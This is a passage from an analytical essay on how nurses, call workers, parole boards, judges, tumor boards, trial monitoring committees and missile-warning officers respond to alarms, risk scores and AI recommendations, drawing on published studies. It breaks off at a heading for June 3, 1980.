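For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit for 2,369 hours. The monitors and ventilators generated 5,967 critical alarms, all of which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. In a typical infant's room, a nurse was already present for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms.

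Most nurses considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but in a survey only 23% reported going straight to the infant's room. They usually looked at a handheld device first and considered what they knew about the infant. Many alarms ended before anyone could have arrived, since the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm lasted longer, and they came sooner for unstable infants than for chronically ill ones.

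These nurses behaved rather like the students who could check. A nurse who stayed out of the room may still have looked at a screen in the corridor, which a camera in the room couldn't record. Joshi and colleagues also did not test whether nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had just heard many false ones, so their 26% does not measure alarm fatigue.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* used a stricter test, counting a response as effective only if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a training manual and 46.9% afterwards. The ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it, which is much harder to defend than looking at the screen and then not going to the patient.

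### Controllers who kept responding

The clearest evidence that false alarms don't always make people stop responding comes from air traffic controllers. Their software sends an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 such alerts, of which 45% were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that their controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

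Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they don't depend on the alert to know what is happening. When a conflict was harder to visualise, they relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received. Their alerts were also true 55% of the time, well above the rate at which Getty and colleagues' participants slowed down. The study therefore doesn't show that people would keep responding if 90% of alerts were false and they could not check them.

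### Alerts that go straight to the response team

Many hospitals now use machine learning to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. They also have *rapid response teams*, small groups of critical care staff who go to patients elsewhere in the hospital. A nurse or doctor usually decides whether to call the team. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, the title of an interview study of nurses who make these calls, suggests why some hesitate. They may fear that if they call the team unnecessarily, it will take the next call less seriously. Delayed calls have been associated with longer hospital stays and more deaths.

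RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score that software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. According to Becker's Hospital Review, staff first adjusted an oversensitive alert and then set three levels, with red for scores of 60 or more. They chose to send alerts directly to the rapid response team rather than to the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse.

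Nahass, Hanna and colleagues compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, gives the main figures.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays in which staff activated the team | 25.3% | 37.5% |
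| Patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. The unadjusted figures imply a drop of 24%, so part of the improvement seems to come from a change in the patients.

Although the notifications were automatic, more than six in ten high-risk stays had no activation, so people were evidently still deciding which notifications warranted one. With the alerts, a team that specialises in such patients made that decision instead of a bedside nurse, so no nurse had to risk raising a false alarm.

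A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of other changes. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the combination. After adjustment, there were about 3.3 fewer deaths and 12.2 more stays with an activation per 100 high-risk patients. If the extra activations alone explained the drop in deaths, about one in four would have saved a life, which seems high. Teams may also have arrived earlier for some patients they would have seen anyway.

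The choice of patients could also matter. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) defines high risk as a score above 60. If newly trained nurses recorded vital signs more often, the software might have caught more brief declines in patients who were not very ill. The death rate among high-risk patients would then have fallen even if treatment had not improved. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem but may not remove it.

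Stronger designs also point to a benefit. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used a regression discontinuity design to evaluate alerts from the same score at one academic hospital. This design compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Among 9,938 patients, the study found that the alerts reduced escalations of care (rapid response activations, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points.

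More activations were part of the success in New Jersey, but this study counted each activation as a bad outcome. The difference makes sense because the alert in this study prompted ward nurses and doctors to work together on the patient, perhaps before anyone needed the team. The number of activations therefore can't show by itself whether a hospital overreacts to its alerts.

NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use an early warning system based on nurses' notes. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken a before-and-after comparison. The system may have worked by alerting colleagues to nurses' concerns that they would not otherwise have heard.

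These results don't show how staff will respond after years of such alerts. Some designers plan for fatigue from the start. According to DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, Duke's deterioration software updates its estimate every 20 minutes but waits six hours after each page before sending another about the same patient. This pause lowers the maximum from 72 pages a day per patient to about four.

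### From the ward to the meeting

Most of this evidence concerns people who respond alone, within seconds or minutes, to alarms they hear all the time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that a nurse reacts to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient during a shift. A committee that sees four alerts a year can't learn how reliable they are in the same way. If 15% of alerts are true, there is about an even chance that all four will be false, and members could easily conclude that the machine is worthless.

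With so few cases, how people remember and explain the last false alarm probably matters more than the overall rate. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, notes that one false public warning usually doesn't weaken people's response to the next warning if they understand why it happened, although repeated false warnings can. False alarms can also leave people more worried. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk Beliefs* links experience of false weather alarms to a heightened sense of risk, and UCI News reports lasting anxiety among many people after Hawaii's false missile alert.

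The benefit of checking should carry over better. A meeting with time to ask for another test is like the students who could inspect the containers, and one with a crowded agenda is closer to the students with too many tasks. The rule for reaching a decision also matters, because it can make a team with the same individual habits look overreactive or indifferent. Suppose three clinicians each respond to a random 15% of alerts, independently of one another. The team responds to 39% of alerts if any one of them can order treatment, but to only 6% if two must agree.

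People in a meeting also rarely see all the alerts, because someone on the ward has usually dismissed many of them already. Suppose a nurse decides which of the 585 alerts from the 10,000 cases to take to a meeting. A nurse with time to check them passes on 80% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. An overloaded nurse passes on only the most striking alerts, which include 40% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

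| | True alerts the meeting sees | False alerts the meeting sees | Share true | True alerts it never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse in between | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0 |
| Nurse with time to check | 72 | 99 | 42% | 18 |
| Overloaded nurse | 36 | 25 | 59% | 54 |

The nurse who misses the most patients also sends the meeting the most reliable alerts. The meeting's members will see that 59% of the alerts they receive are true, but they won't see the 54 true alerts that the nurse dismissed. If the hospital later sends them every alert directly, only 15% will be true, but members may still treat each alert as 59% likely to be true. Staff on the ward can therefore ignore a system while people in the meeting trust it too much, and the first problem helps cause the second. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these studies followed the same alerts from a ward to a meeting.

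A consultant who knows that only 15% of alerts are true may also make the opposite mistake and apply that figure to an alert that a careful nurse has already checked. If a miss is three times as harmful as a needless response, responding is justified when the chance that an alert is true exceeds 25%. The consultant would therefore wait, although the checked alert has a 42% chance of being true. To weigh an alert correctly, the members of a meeting need to know who looked at it before them, what that person checked and how many similar alerts the ward dismissed that month.

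## Risk scores in boards, panels and committees

A parole board or a panel of cancer doctors usually gets one score or recommendation per case, along with a file and some time to read it, whereas a nurse may hear alarms all day. Agencies record each decision, but seldom what the same people would have decided without the score. Two of the most useful studies got around this problem by using accidents: a software fault and forecasts that arrived too late for a hearing.

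### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For most reports, the worker who takes the call decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has used public records to estimate how likely each child is to be the subject of another report or to be placed outside the home. The worker sees the highest estimate for any child in the case as a score from 1 to 20, and can also look up the records. If the placement score reaches 18, the software labels the investigation mandatory, but the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

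During the tool's first 17 months, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

The tool changed which reports the county investigated. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because it had no resources for more. Among cases whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, it investigated 58% before the tool and 71% afterwards. The share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63% to 56%.

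Workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the software understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second, so workers had evidently noticed real differences between the cases.

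Workers may not have recognised the scores as wrong. Calls about children in serious danger probably sound worse, so workers who judged every call only on its content would have produced the same pattern. The jump in investigations when the tool arrived shows that many workers did look at the scores, but not in which cases. The 57% is also well above the county's average of 45%. Some of those families may have been riskier than average anyway, but the mistaken label may have led to investigations that would not otherwise have happened.

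A worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labeled mandatory, and together they closed about a third of these cases. The study's figures cover only final decisions, so they don't show how many requests supervisors refused or whether a supervisor ever persuaded a worker not to follow the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records, which were correct even when the software misread them, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New employees may not develop the same skill.

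*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined the effect of overrides in four years of the county's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the individual decisions were more accurate.

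Evidence on groups is rarer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial in Colorado, where teams discuss child welfare reports. Children were less likely to go to hospital with an injury when the team could see a risk score. The trial is stronger evidence of a benefit than Allegheny County's records.

### A parole board that already agreed with its forecasts

Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2012, after a series of murders by people on parole. For each inmate, the software predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or no arrest, and graded the forecast's reliability as low, medium or high. Between July and December 2012, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing. This allowed Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, to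 compare inmates who had the same forecast but differed in whether the board saw it.

Among 14,283 inmates at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. About half of this difference may be due to which inmates had forecasts. Staff prioritized inmates serving time for violence when preparing forecasts, so these inmates made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. The board was about 10 percentage points less likely to release them than other inmates, which would lower the release rate in the group with forecasts by about 2 points.

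The table shows the share of inmates the board released when the forecast was highly reliable.

| Current sentence | Forecast | Board did not see it | Board saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Nonviolent crime | Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Nonviolent crime | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent crime | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
| Violent crime | Nonviolent arrest | 47% | 45% |
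| Violent crime | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

When the board had seen the forecasts, it released 73% of inmates with a nonviolent sentence and the best forecast, and 39% of those with the worst, a gap of 34 points (last column). Almost half of that gap (16 points) was also present when the board had not seen the forecasts, so the last column alone would exaggerate how much the board relied on the software. The board and the software used much of the same information, including each inmate's behavior in prison, and often reached the same view separately.

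The table shows a large drop among inmates serving time for a nonviolent crime whom the software expected to become violent. A similar drop, from 61% to 43%, occurred among inmates with a violent sentence and a medium-reliability forecast of violence. The forecast would tell the board more about the first group, whose sentences gave no warning of violence, but the second drop suggests that this new information may not explain the first. Berk does not give the number of inmates behind each percentage and finds no evidence that the overall pattern of releases changed.

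Berk also estimated how many individual decisions the forecasts might have reversed. He trained a statistical model on decisions the board made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 inmates whose cases the board decided without them. The model projected that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of those it released and released 48% of those it refused. These reversals come to about 29% of cases. But Berk's models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30% of the time, so a model like this would have disagreed with about as many decisions even if the forecasts had no effect. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

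The results for later crime look better. Berk compared people released before and after the forecasts became routine and found that the odds of an arrest on parole fell by 19% for nonviolent crimes and 34% for violent ones. The share of people arrested fell from about 35% to about 30%.

It's hard to see how such small changes in the board's decisions could have had so large an effect. If each person the board newly kept in prison was 35 percentage points more likely to be arrested than the person it released instead, the board would have had to swap about one in seven parolees to lower the arrest rate by 5 points. The board's decisions may have changed more after the introductory period, as Berk suggests, or officers may have begun supervising parolees differently at about the same time. Discussions about the new forecasts might also have led members to read the old files more carefully.

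### Judges who decide alone

Courts offer a comparison with groups because a single judge usually decides the sentence. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) explain that courts often adopt risk scores hoping to send fewer people to prison, but that the effect depends on how judges use them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that after Virginia's judges began to receive scores for people convicted of felonies, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, although judges had explicit instructions to use them to reduce the prison population, according to an abstract of the research published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021).

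Judges departed from the recommendations in a consistent way, which suggests that they were pursuing other goals. The working paper Stevenson and Doleac (2019) identifies leniency toward young defendants as one of these goals. Young defendants tend to have high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A lenient judge may therefore accept the score as a measure of risk and still think the defendant deserves a lighter sentence.

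De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh. When a software fault produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, call workers showed the opposite tendency and mostly corrected scores that were too low. A single measure of how much people trust a score would miss this, because they may accept its errors in one direction and resist them in the other.

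Overrides can also be unfair. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention before trial, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues.

These studies don't show whether a board treats a score differently than a judge does. The parole board and the judges had different scores, laws and defendants, and nobody has given the same cases to both.

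### Tumor boards that see the AI's answer last

A *tumor board* is a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and other specialists who agree on a treatment plan for each cancer patient. In two studies, boards reached a decision as usual, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their plan. This design shows the group's decision both before and after the recommendation, which court and parole records cannot show.

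*A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, describes a board in Bangalore that used Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, between 2016 and 2018. The board changed its plan in 136 of the 1,000 cases. The reasons it gave were newer evidence supplied by Watson (55% of the changes), a better personalized alternative (30%), and new insights from patient data and clinical experience (15%).

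Somashekhar and colleagues also report that Watson and the board agreed in 92% of cases, but don't say whether this was before or after the changes. If it was before, they disagreed in only 80 cases, so at least 56 of the changes came in cases where they already counted as agreeing. This is possible because Watson sorts several treatments into "recommended" and "for consideration", so a board could switch from one acceptable option to another. If it was after, and every change was toward Watson's advice, the board initially disagreed with Watson in 216 cases and changed its decision in 63% of them. The figures could therefore fit either a board that made minor adjustments or one that usually deferred when Watson disagreed.

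A tumor board in Mainz, Germany, changed its plans far less often. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 17 patients to two small language models that ran on an ordinary laptop. Board members did not know in advance which cases the models had processed. They changed one plan, after a model flagged an incidental scan finding that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of change could be anywhere from 0% to 29%, so the result doesn't conflict with the one from Bangalore.

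The board in Mainz also had less freedom to change its mind, because an ethics committee required members to decide before they saw the models' advice and allowed a change only if the board had overlooked or misjudged something. Deciding first protects members' independent judgment, but the experiments with pairs suggest that a group that has already agreed on an answer may give advice too little weight.

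Members rated the models' advice as potentially dangerous to the patient in 27% of ratings for one model and 17% for the other. In one case, a model mistook a diagnostic tonsil removal for surgery meant to cure the cancer. Members who had the patient's full history could catch such errors. The best systems available in 2026 are much stronger than these models, but their mistakes may be more convincing.

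The change in the Mainz case was easy to justify because the finding was on the scan and checking it carried little risk. In Bangalore, only the board that made the 136 changes judged them. Neither study followed patients to see whether they did better, and a patient can receive only one of the two plans. Neither study had a comparison in which the board reviewed the case a second time without AI, so some plans might have changed anyway.

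When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether the changes people make after seeing AI advice are improvements. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors working alone looked for signs of cancer in the esophagus. After seeing AI advice, they changed 91 wrong answers to right ones and 31 right answers to wrong ones. If a tumor board revised its plans with the same success rate, it would make about one harmful change for every three helpful ones.

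For tumor boards, the nearest substitute is a blind rating of the board's plan and the AI's. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two blinded raters assessed plans for 242 gynecological cancer patients. They considered the board's plan completely appropriate in 71.4% of ratings and ChatGPT-5's in 56.8%. By this measure, a board that always switched to the AI's plan would do worse, but one that switched only when it recognised that the AI's plan was better could still improve.

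### New information and new advice

Watson and the language models worked mostly from records the board already had, but some scores add information the board could not otherwise get. One test measures the activity of 12 genes in a colon tumor and calculates the risk that the cancer will return. In *Impact of the 12-gene recurrence score assay on deciding adjuvant chemotherapy*, individual doctors recorded their recommendations before and after seeing this score, and changed 40% of them. For stage II cancer alone, they changed 30%.

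Boards' plans often conflict with the same score. *Impact of the 12-gene recurrence score in influencing adjuvant chemotherapy prescription*, a meta-analysis, found a conflict for 20% of stage II patients (120 of 599). In a larger set of conflicting cases, chemotherapy was dropped from the plan for 73% of patients and added for 27%. Doctors who change their minds this often aren't necessarily overreacting, since the test gives them new information about the tumor. How often a group should change its decisions depends on how much it learns, so a 40% rate of change can be reasonable for a gene test but alarming for a summary of a file that everyone has read.

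Most research on AI in tumor boards measures only agreement. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which the AI's agreement with a board, a guideline or usual practice ranged from 23.2% to 99%. A more recent study, *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, found that GPT-5.5 matched a breast cancer board on 90.8% of 688 treatment decisions.

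A board and an AI system can agree often even if the AI has no influence on the board. If they choose independently between the same two treatments, and each picks the standard one 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement also doesn't make a plan right. Liu, Wang and He (2026) point out in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* that boards make mistakes and that different boards can reach different decisions.

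Only one of the 59 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed compared decisions before and after a board began to use a system. In that study, French breast cancer boards followed guidelines in 79.2% of cases before they had a program called OncoDoc2 and in 93.4% afterwards. The increase suggests that the program influenced decisions, and following guidelines is a better standard than agreeing with the software. But boards sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so some of the increase may have come from patients who needed an exception.

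Randomized trials could show whether a tool influences a board's decisions or merely agrees with them, but several measure something else. *Impact of OncoDoc2 on guideline compliance in the management of breast cancer*, the registration of a later trial, defines success as the share of board decisions that comply with OncoDoc2's recommendations, so a board that followed a wrong recommendation would count as a success. *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* describes a trial that assigns liver cancer patients to a board with or without an algorithm. This design is good for detecting influence, but the trial's main hypothesis is that the algorithm will agree with the ordinary boards. Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* describes a 2026 trial of AI tools for tumor boards, but its 60 participants are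 junior doctors writing reports rather than boards making decisions.

### Committees that decide whether to stop a trial

Large medical trials usually have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of independent doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. If a new drug seems to be saving lives, they must decide whether it's still right to withhold it from half the patients. The trial's designers usually set a threshold in advance, called a *stopping boundary*. Crossing it works much like an alert, because a computed value passes a limit and the committee must then discuss what to do.

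The boundary is there because repeated checking produces false alarms. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good treatments. Checking the growing data five times at that level raises the chance to about 14%. Designers therefore demand much stronger evidence early on. One common boundary requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors halfway through a trial, compared with about 2 in an ordinary test. (A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate.)

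Even with a strict boundary, trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a drug really prevents 4 deaths per 100 patients. Halfway through the trial, the standard error is also 4 deaths per 100, so the committee would consider stopping only if the drug seemed to prevent at least 11. A trial of this drug can reach that figure only if luck adds a lot to the real effect. About 4% of such trials would cross the boundary, and on average they would show a benefit of nearly 13 deaths per 100, about three times the real benefit.

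*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) looked for this pattern by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials found that a treatment reduced a risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43% (0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57). The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and a formal stopping rule didn't remove it.

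Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. If the trials with the luckiest results stop early, those that continue have slightly less lucky results than average, so completed trials can understate the benefit. In the example, this effect is small, because only 4% of trials stop and the rest still show a benefit of almost 4 deaths per 100 at the halfway point. It would be larger if many trials stopped early.

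A committee can therefore be right to stop a trial and still overestimate the drug's benefit if members take the result at face value. Doctors who later read the trial may do the same. A committee that knows of earlier research can correct for this. If earlier trials suggest that the drug prevents about 4 deaths per 100 patients and are as precise as the new data, members who see an apparent benefit of 12 should expect about 8.

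Committees usually treat the boundary as advice. They also consider side effects, whether the benefit is likely to last and what other trials have found before making a recommendation to the trial's sponsor. *Be Skeptical About Unexpected Large Apparent Treatment Effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes a British leukemia trial that compared four courses of chemotherapy with five. Early results suggested that the extra course cut the risk of death by about half. The committee thought so large an effect was implausible and let the trial continue, and the benefit disappeared as more data came in. One success doesn't show how often committees are right to wait, and waiting can lead to deaths when the benefit is real. Committees discuss interim results in private, so outsiders seldom learn who argued for what.

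### What a record of the decision leaves out

In each of these settings, something other than the score could explain part of the result.

| Decision | Who decided | What researchers compared | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse reports in Allegheny County | One worker, sometimes with a supervisor | Cases with the same displayed score but different corrected scores | Workers relied on the call and ignored the score |
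| Parole in Pennsylvania | A board | Hearings with and without a forecast | Inmates with forecasts were more often serving time for violence |
| Cancer treatment in Bangalore and Mainz | A board | The plan before and after AI advice | A second look alone would have changed some plans |
| Stopping a medical trial | A committee, advising a sponsor | Trials that stopped early and completed trials | Completed trials slightly understate the benefit |

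None of this research can show what discussion added. Suppose three of five board members favor surgery before they see an AI recommendation for surgery, and all five favor it afterwards. The record shows the same plan both times, although two members switched. If the AI instead recommends chemotherapy and persuades just one of the three, the recorded plan changes from surgery to chemotherapy. The two who switched in the first case might have believed the AI, or might have given in to their colleagues.

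To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need each member's private opinion before seeing the score, after seeing it and after the discussion. It would also help to have individuals judge the same cases alone, as in the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues. Boards could collect private opinions with a short form, though members may behave differently when they know someone is recording their first answers.

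### When overriding a score adds error

The strongest argument for deferring to scores is that simple statistical rules usually do at least as well as experts. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two on questions in medicine and psychology. Depending on how they counted, the statistical method was clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Where a rule is at least as good as the experts, cheaper and more consistent, there's little reason to let people overrule it freely.

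The findings on parole are similar. In Pennsylvania, 58% of people whom the board released at their first hearing were arrested again within two years. Berk projected that the rate would have been 27% if the board had released only inmates for whom the software forecast no arrest. The board would probably have released far fewer people under that rule, so the lower rate wouldn't be due purely to greater accuracy. In New York, *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* argues that the state's board made the opposite mistake and refused parole to inmates it could safely have released.

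Such comparisons are limited because researchers know what happened to the inmates a board released, but not what the others would have done if released. If a board kept some people in prison because of something it learned at the hearing, such as a threat against a former partner, a model trained on released inmates will underestimate the danger those people posed.

Overriding a good score improves accuracy only if the board picks out the score's errors much more often than chance would. Suppose a score gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and both kinds of error are equally bad. A board that overrides 30 cases at random corrects 6 errors and spoils 24 right answers, so accuracy falls to 62%. To break even, 15 of its 30 overrides must correct errors, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

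The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued for statistical prediction in the 1950s, allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you know that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. But people treat ordinary details as exceptional, and so override formulas far too often.

Several of these overrides do look like broken-leg cases, in which people have relevant information that the software lacks. Call workers in Allegheny County could read records that the software had misread. Wu and colleagues describe Oncoguide, a program that turns Dutch cancer guidelines into recommendations. Boards departed from it for reasons that included other illnesses, unusual tumor features and a place in a clinical trial. In one study of colorectal cancer, the guidelines had no recommendation in 92% of the cases where the board and the program disagreed.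 Liu and colleagues report that boards overruled AI advice because of earlier side effects or a patient's wishes, which the software had no record of.

Other overrides only reweigh facts already in the score. The Pennsylvania forecasts, for example, took prison misconduct into account. A board member who sees a favorable forecast and votes against release because of that misconduct is counting it twice, unless there's reason to think the software gave it too little weight. If members had to name the fact behind each override, the chair could check whether the score already included it. That check wouldn't settle cases like those of the young defendants in Virginia, where the judge may not have disputed any of the facts behind the score.

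## Records of conferences called by missile-warning computers

Parole boards and tumor boards keep records of the cases they decide, but outsiders seldom learn how many alerts never reached a meeting. US missile warning is an exception. Around 1980, its computers and sensors set off formal conferences several times a day. Two senators published a count of these conferences after false alarms sent bomber crews to their aircraft twice in one week.

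### Three kinds of conference

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, analyzed warning data inside a mountain in Colorado. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars tracked the missile. NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup center in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the U.S. bombers and land-based missiles. When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts began a conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three kinds of conference and how often each took place.

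| Conference | Who joined | What it was for | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Judging whether the data showed a threat | 3,850 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the kind of threat and ordering first steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Deciding how to respond | 0 |

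Most display conferences were routine. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detected natural sources of heat. Operators also called a conference when they repositioned a sensor. Only 147 of the 3,850 conferences (3.8%) concerned a detection that might have threatened North America. There was one threat assessment conference for every 37 of those 147, or about one for every 960 display conferences. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

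These ratios are approximate, since an officer could call a threat assessment conference without first calling a lower-level one. The count of four is probably right, although GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth, on June 6, 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, places the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference.

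### What the count adds to the famous cases

The senators' count shows that officers routinely dismissed alarms. The command posts held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and 12 a day in the first half of 1980. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which duty officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. Histories of nuclear near misses start with the alarms that went furthest, and those cases alone don't show how often officers escalated an alarm.

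Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with something a radar or satellite had actually detected, roughly one for every 70 possible threats. The other two began with false data from NORAD's own computers. Surviving records describe six such computer or test-data errors between November 1979 and June 1980, so about one in three led to a threat assessment conference. That share overstates the true rate, because NORAD kept no records of these errors before June 1980 and minor ones have probably been lost, but the difference is still large. Officers saw unusual heat signatures every day, while many had no experience with computer errors that produced false reports of missiles.

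There was no attack in these 18 months, so the count can't show whether the officers would have recognized one. A group that dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have had a perfect record. How often a threat assessment would lead to an attack conference is even less certain. None of the four did, but the chance that the next one would could still have been almost one in two.

Nobody knows how well the highest-level conference would have worked, and the best evidence comes from a rehearsal. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown and others relied on "human safeguards" to catch the machines' mistakes. But Carter's deputy national security adviser later told the Archive that when Carter took part in a practice attack conference, more than 20 people were on the line and Carter did not know who most of them were. Carter thought there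 were too many. In a real conference, a president might have had only a few minutes to work out whose opinion mattered.

### November 9, 1979

Screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a mass missile attack. Data from a simulated attack, meant for testing the computers, had got into the live warning system.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, forwarded Brown's account of what followed. Staff at NORAD could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one, while the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that did not fit a real attack. At about the same time, NORAD's staff saw that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The screens also showed more than 200 submarine-launched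 missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working and detected none.

The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to state that it was confident no attack was under way, which may be a later point in the same process.

Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the readiness of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, however, reports that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account is probably the better source on this point because it was a top-secret report to his own president within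 two weeks of the event, although he had an interest in presenting the incident as well handled.

The failure was never fully explained. After four months of tests, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) reported that investigators could not reproduce it and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### June 3, 1980

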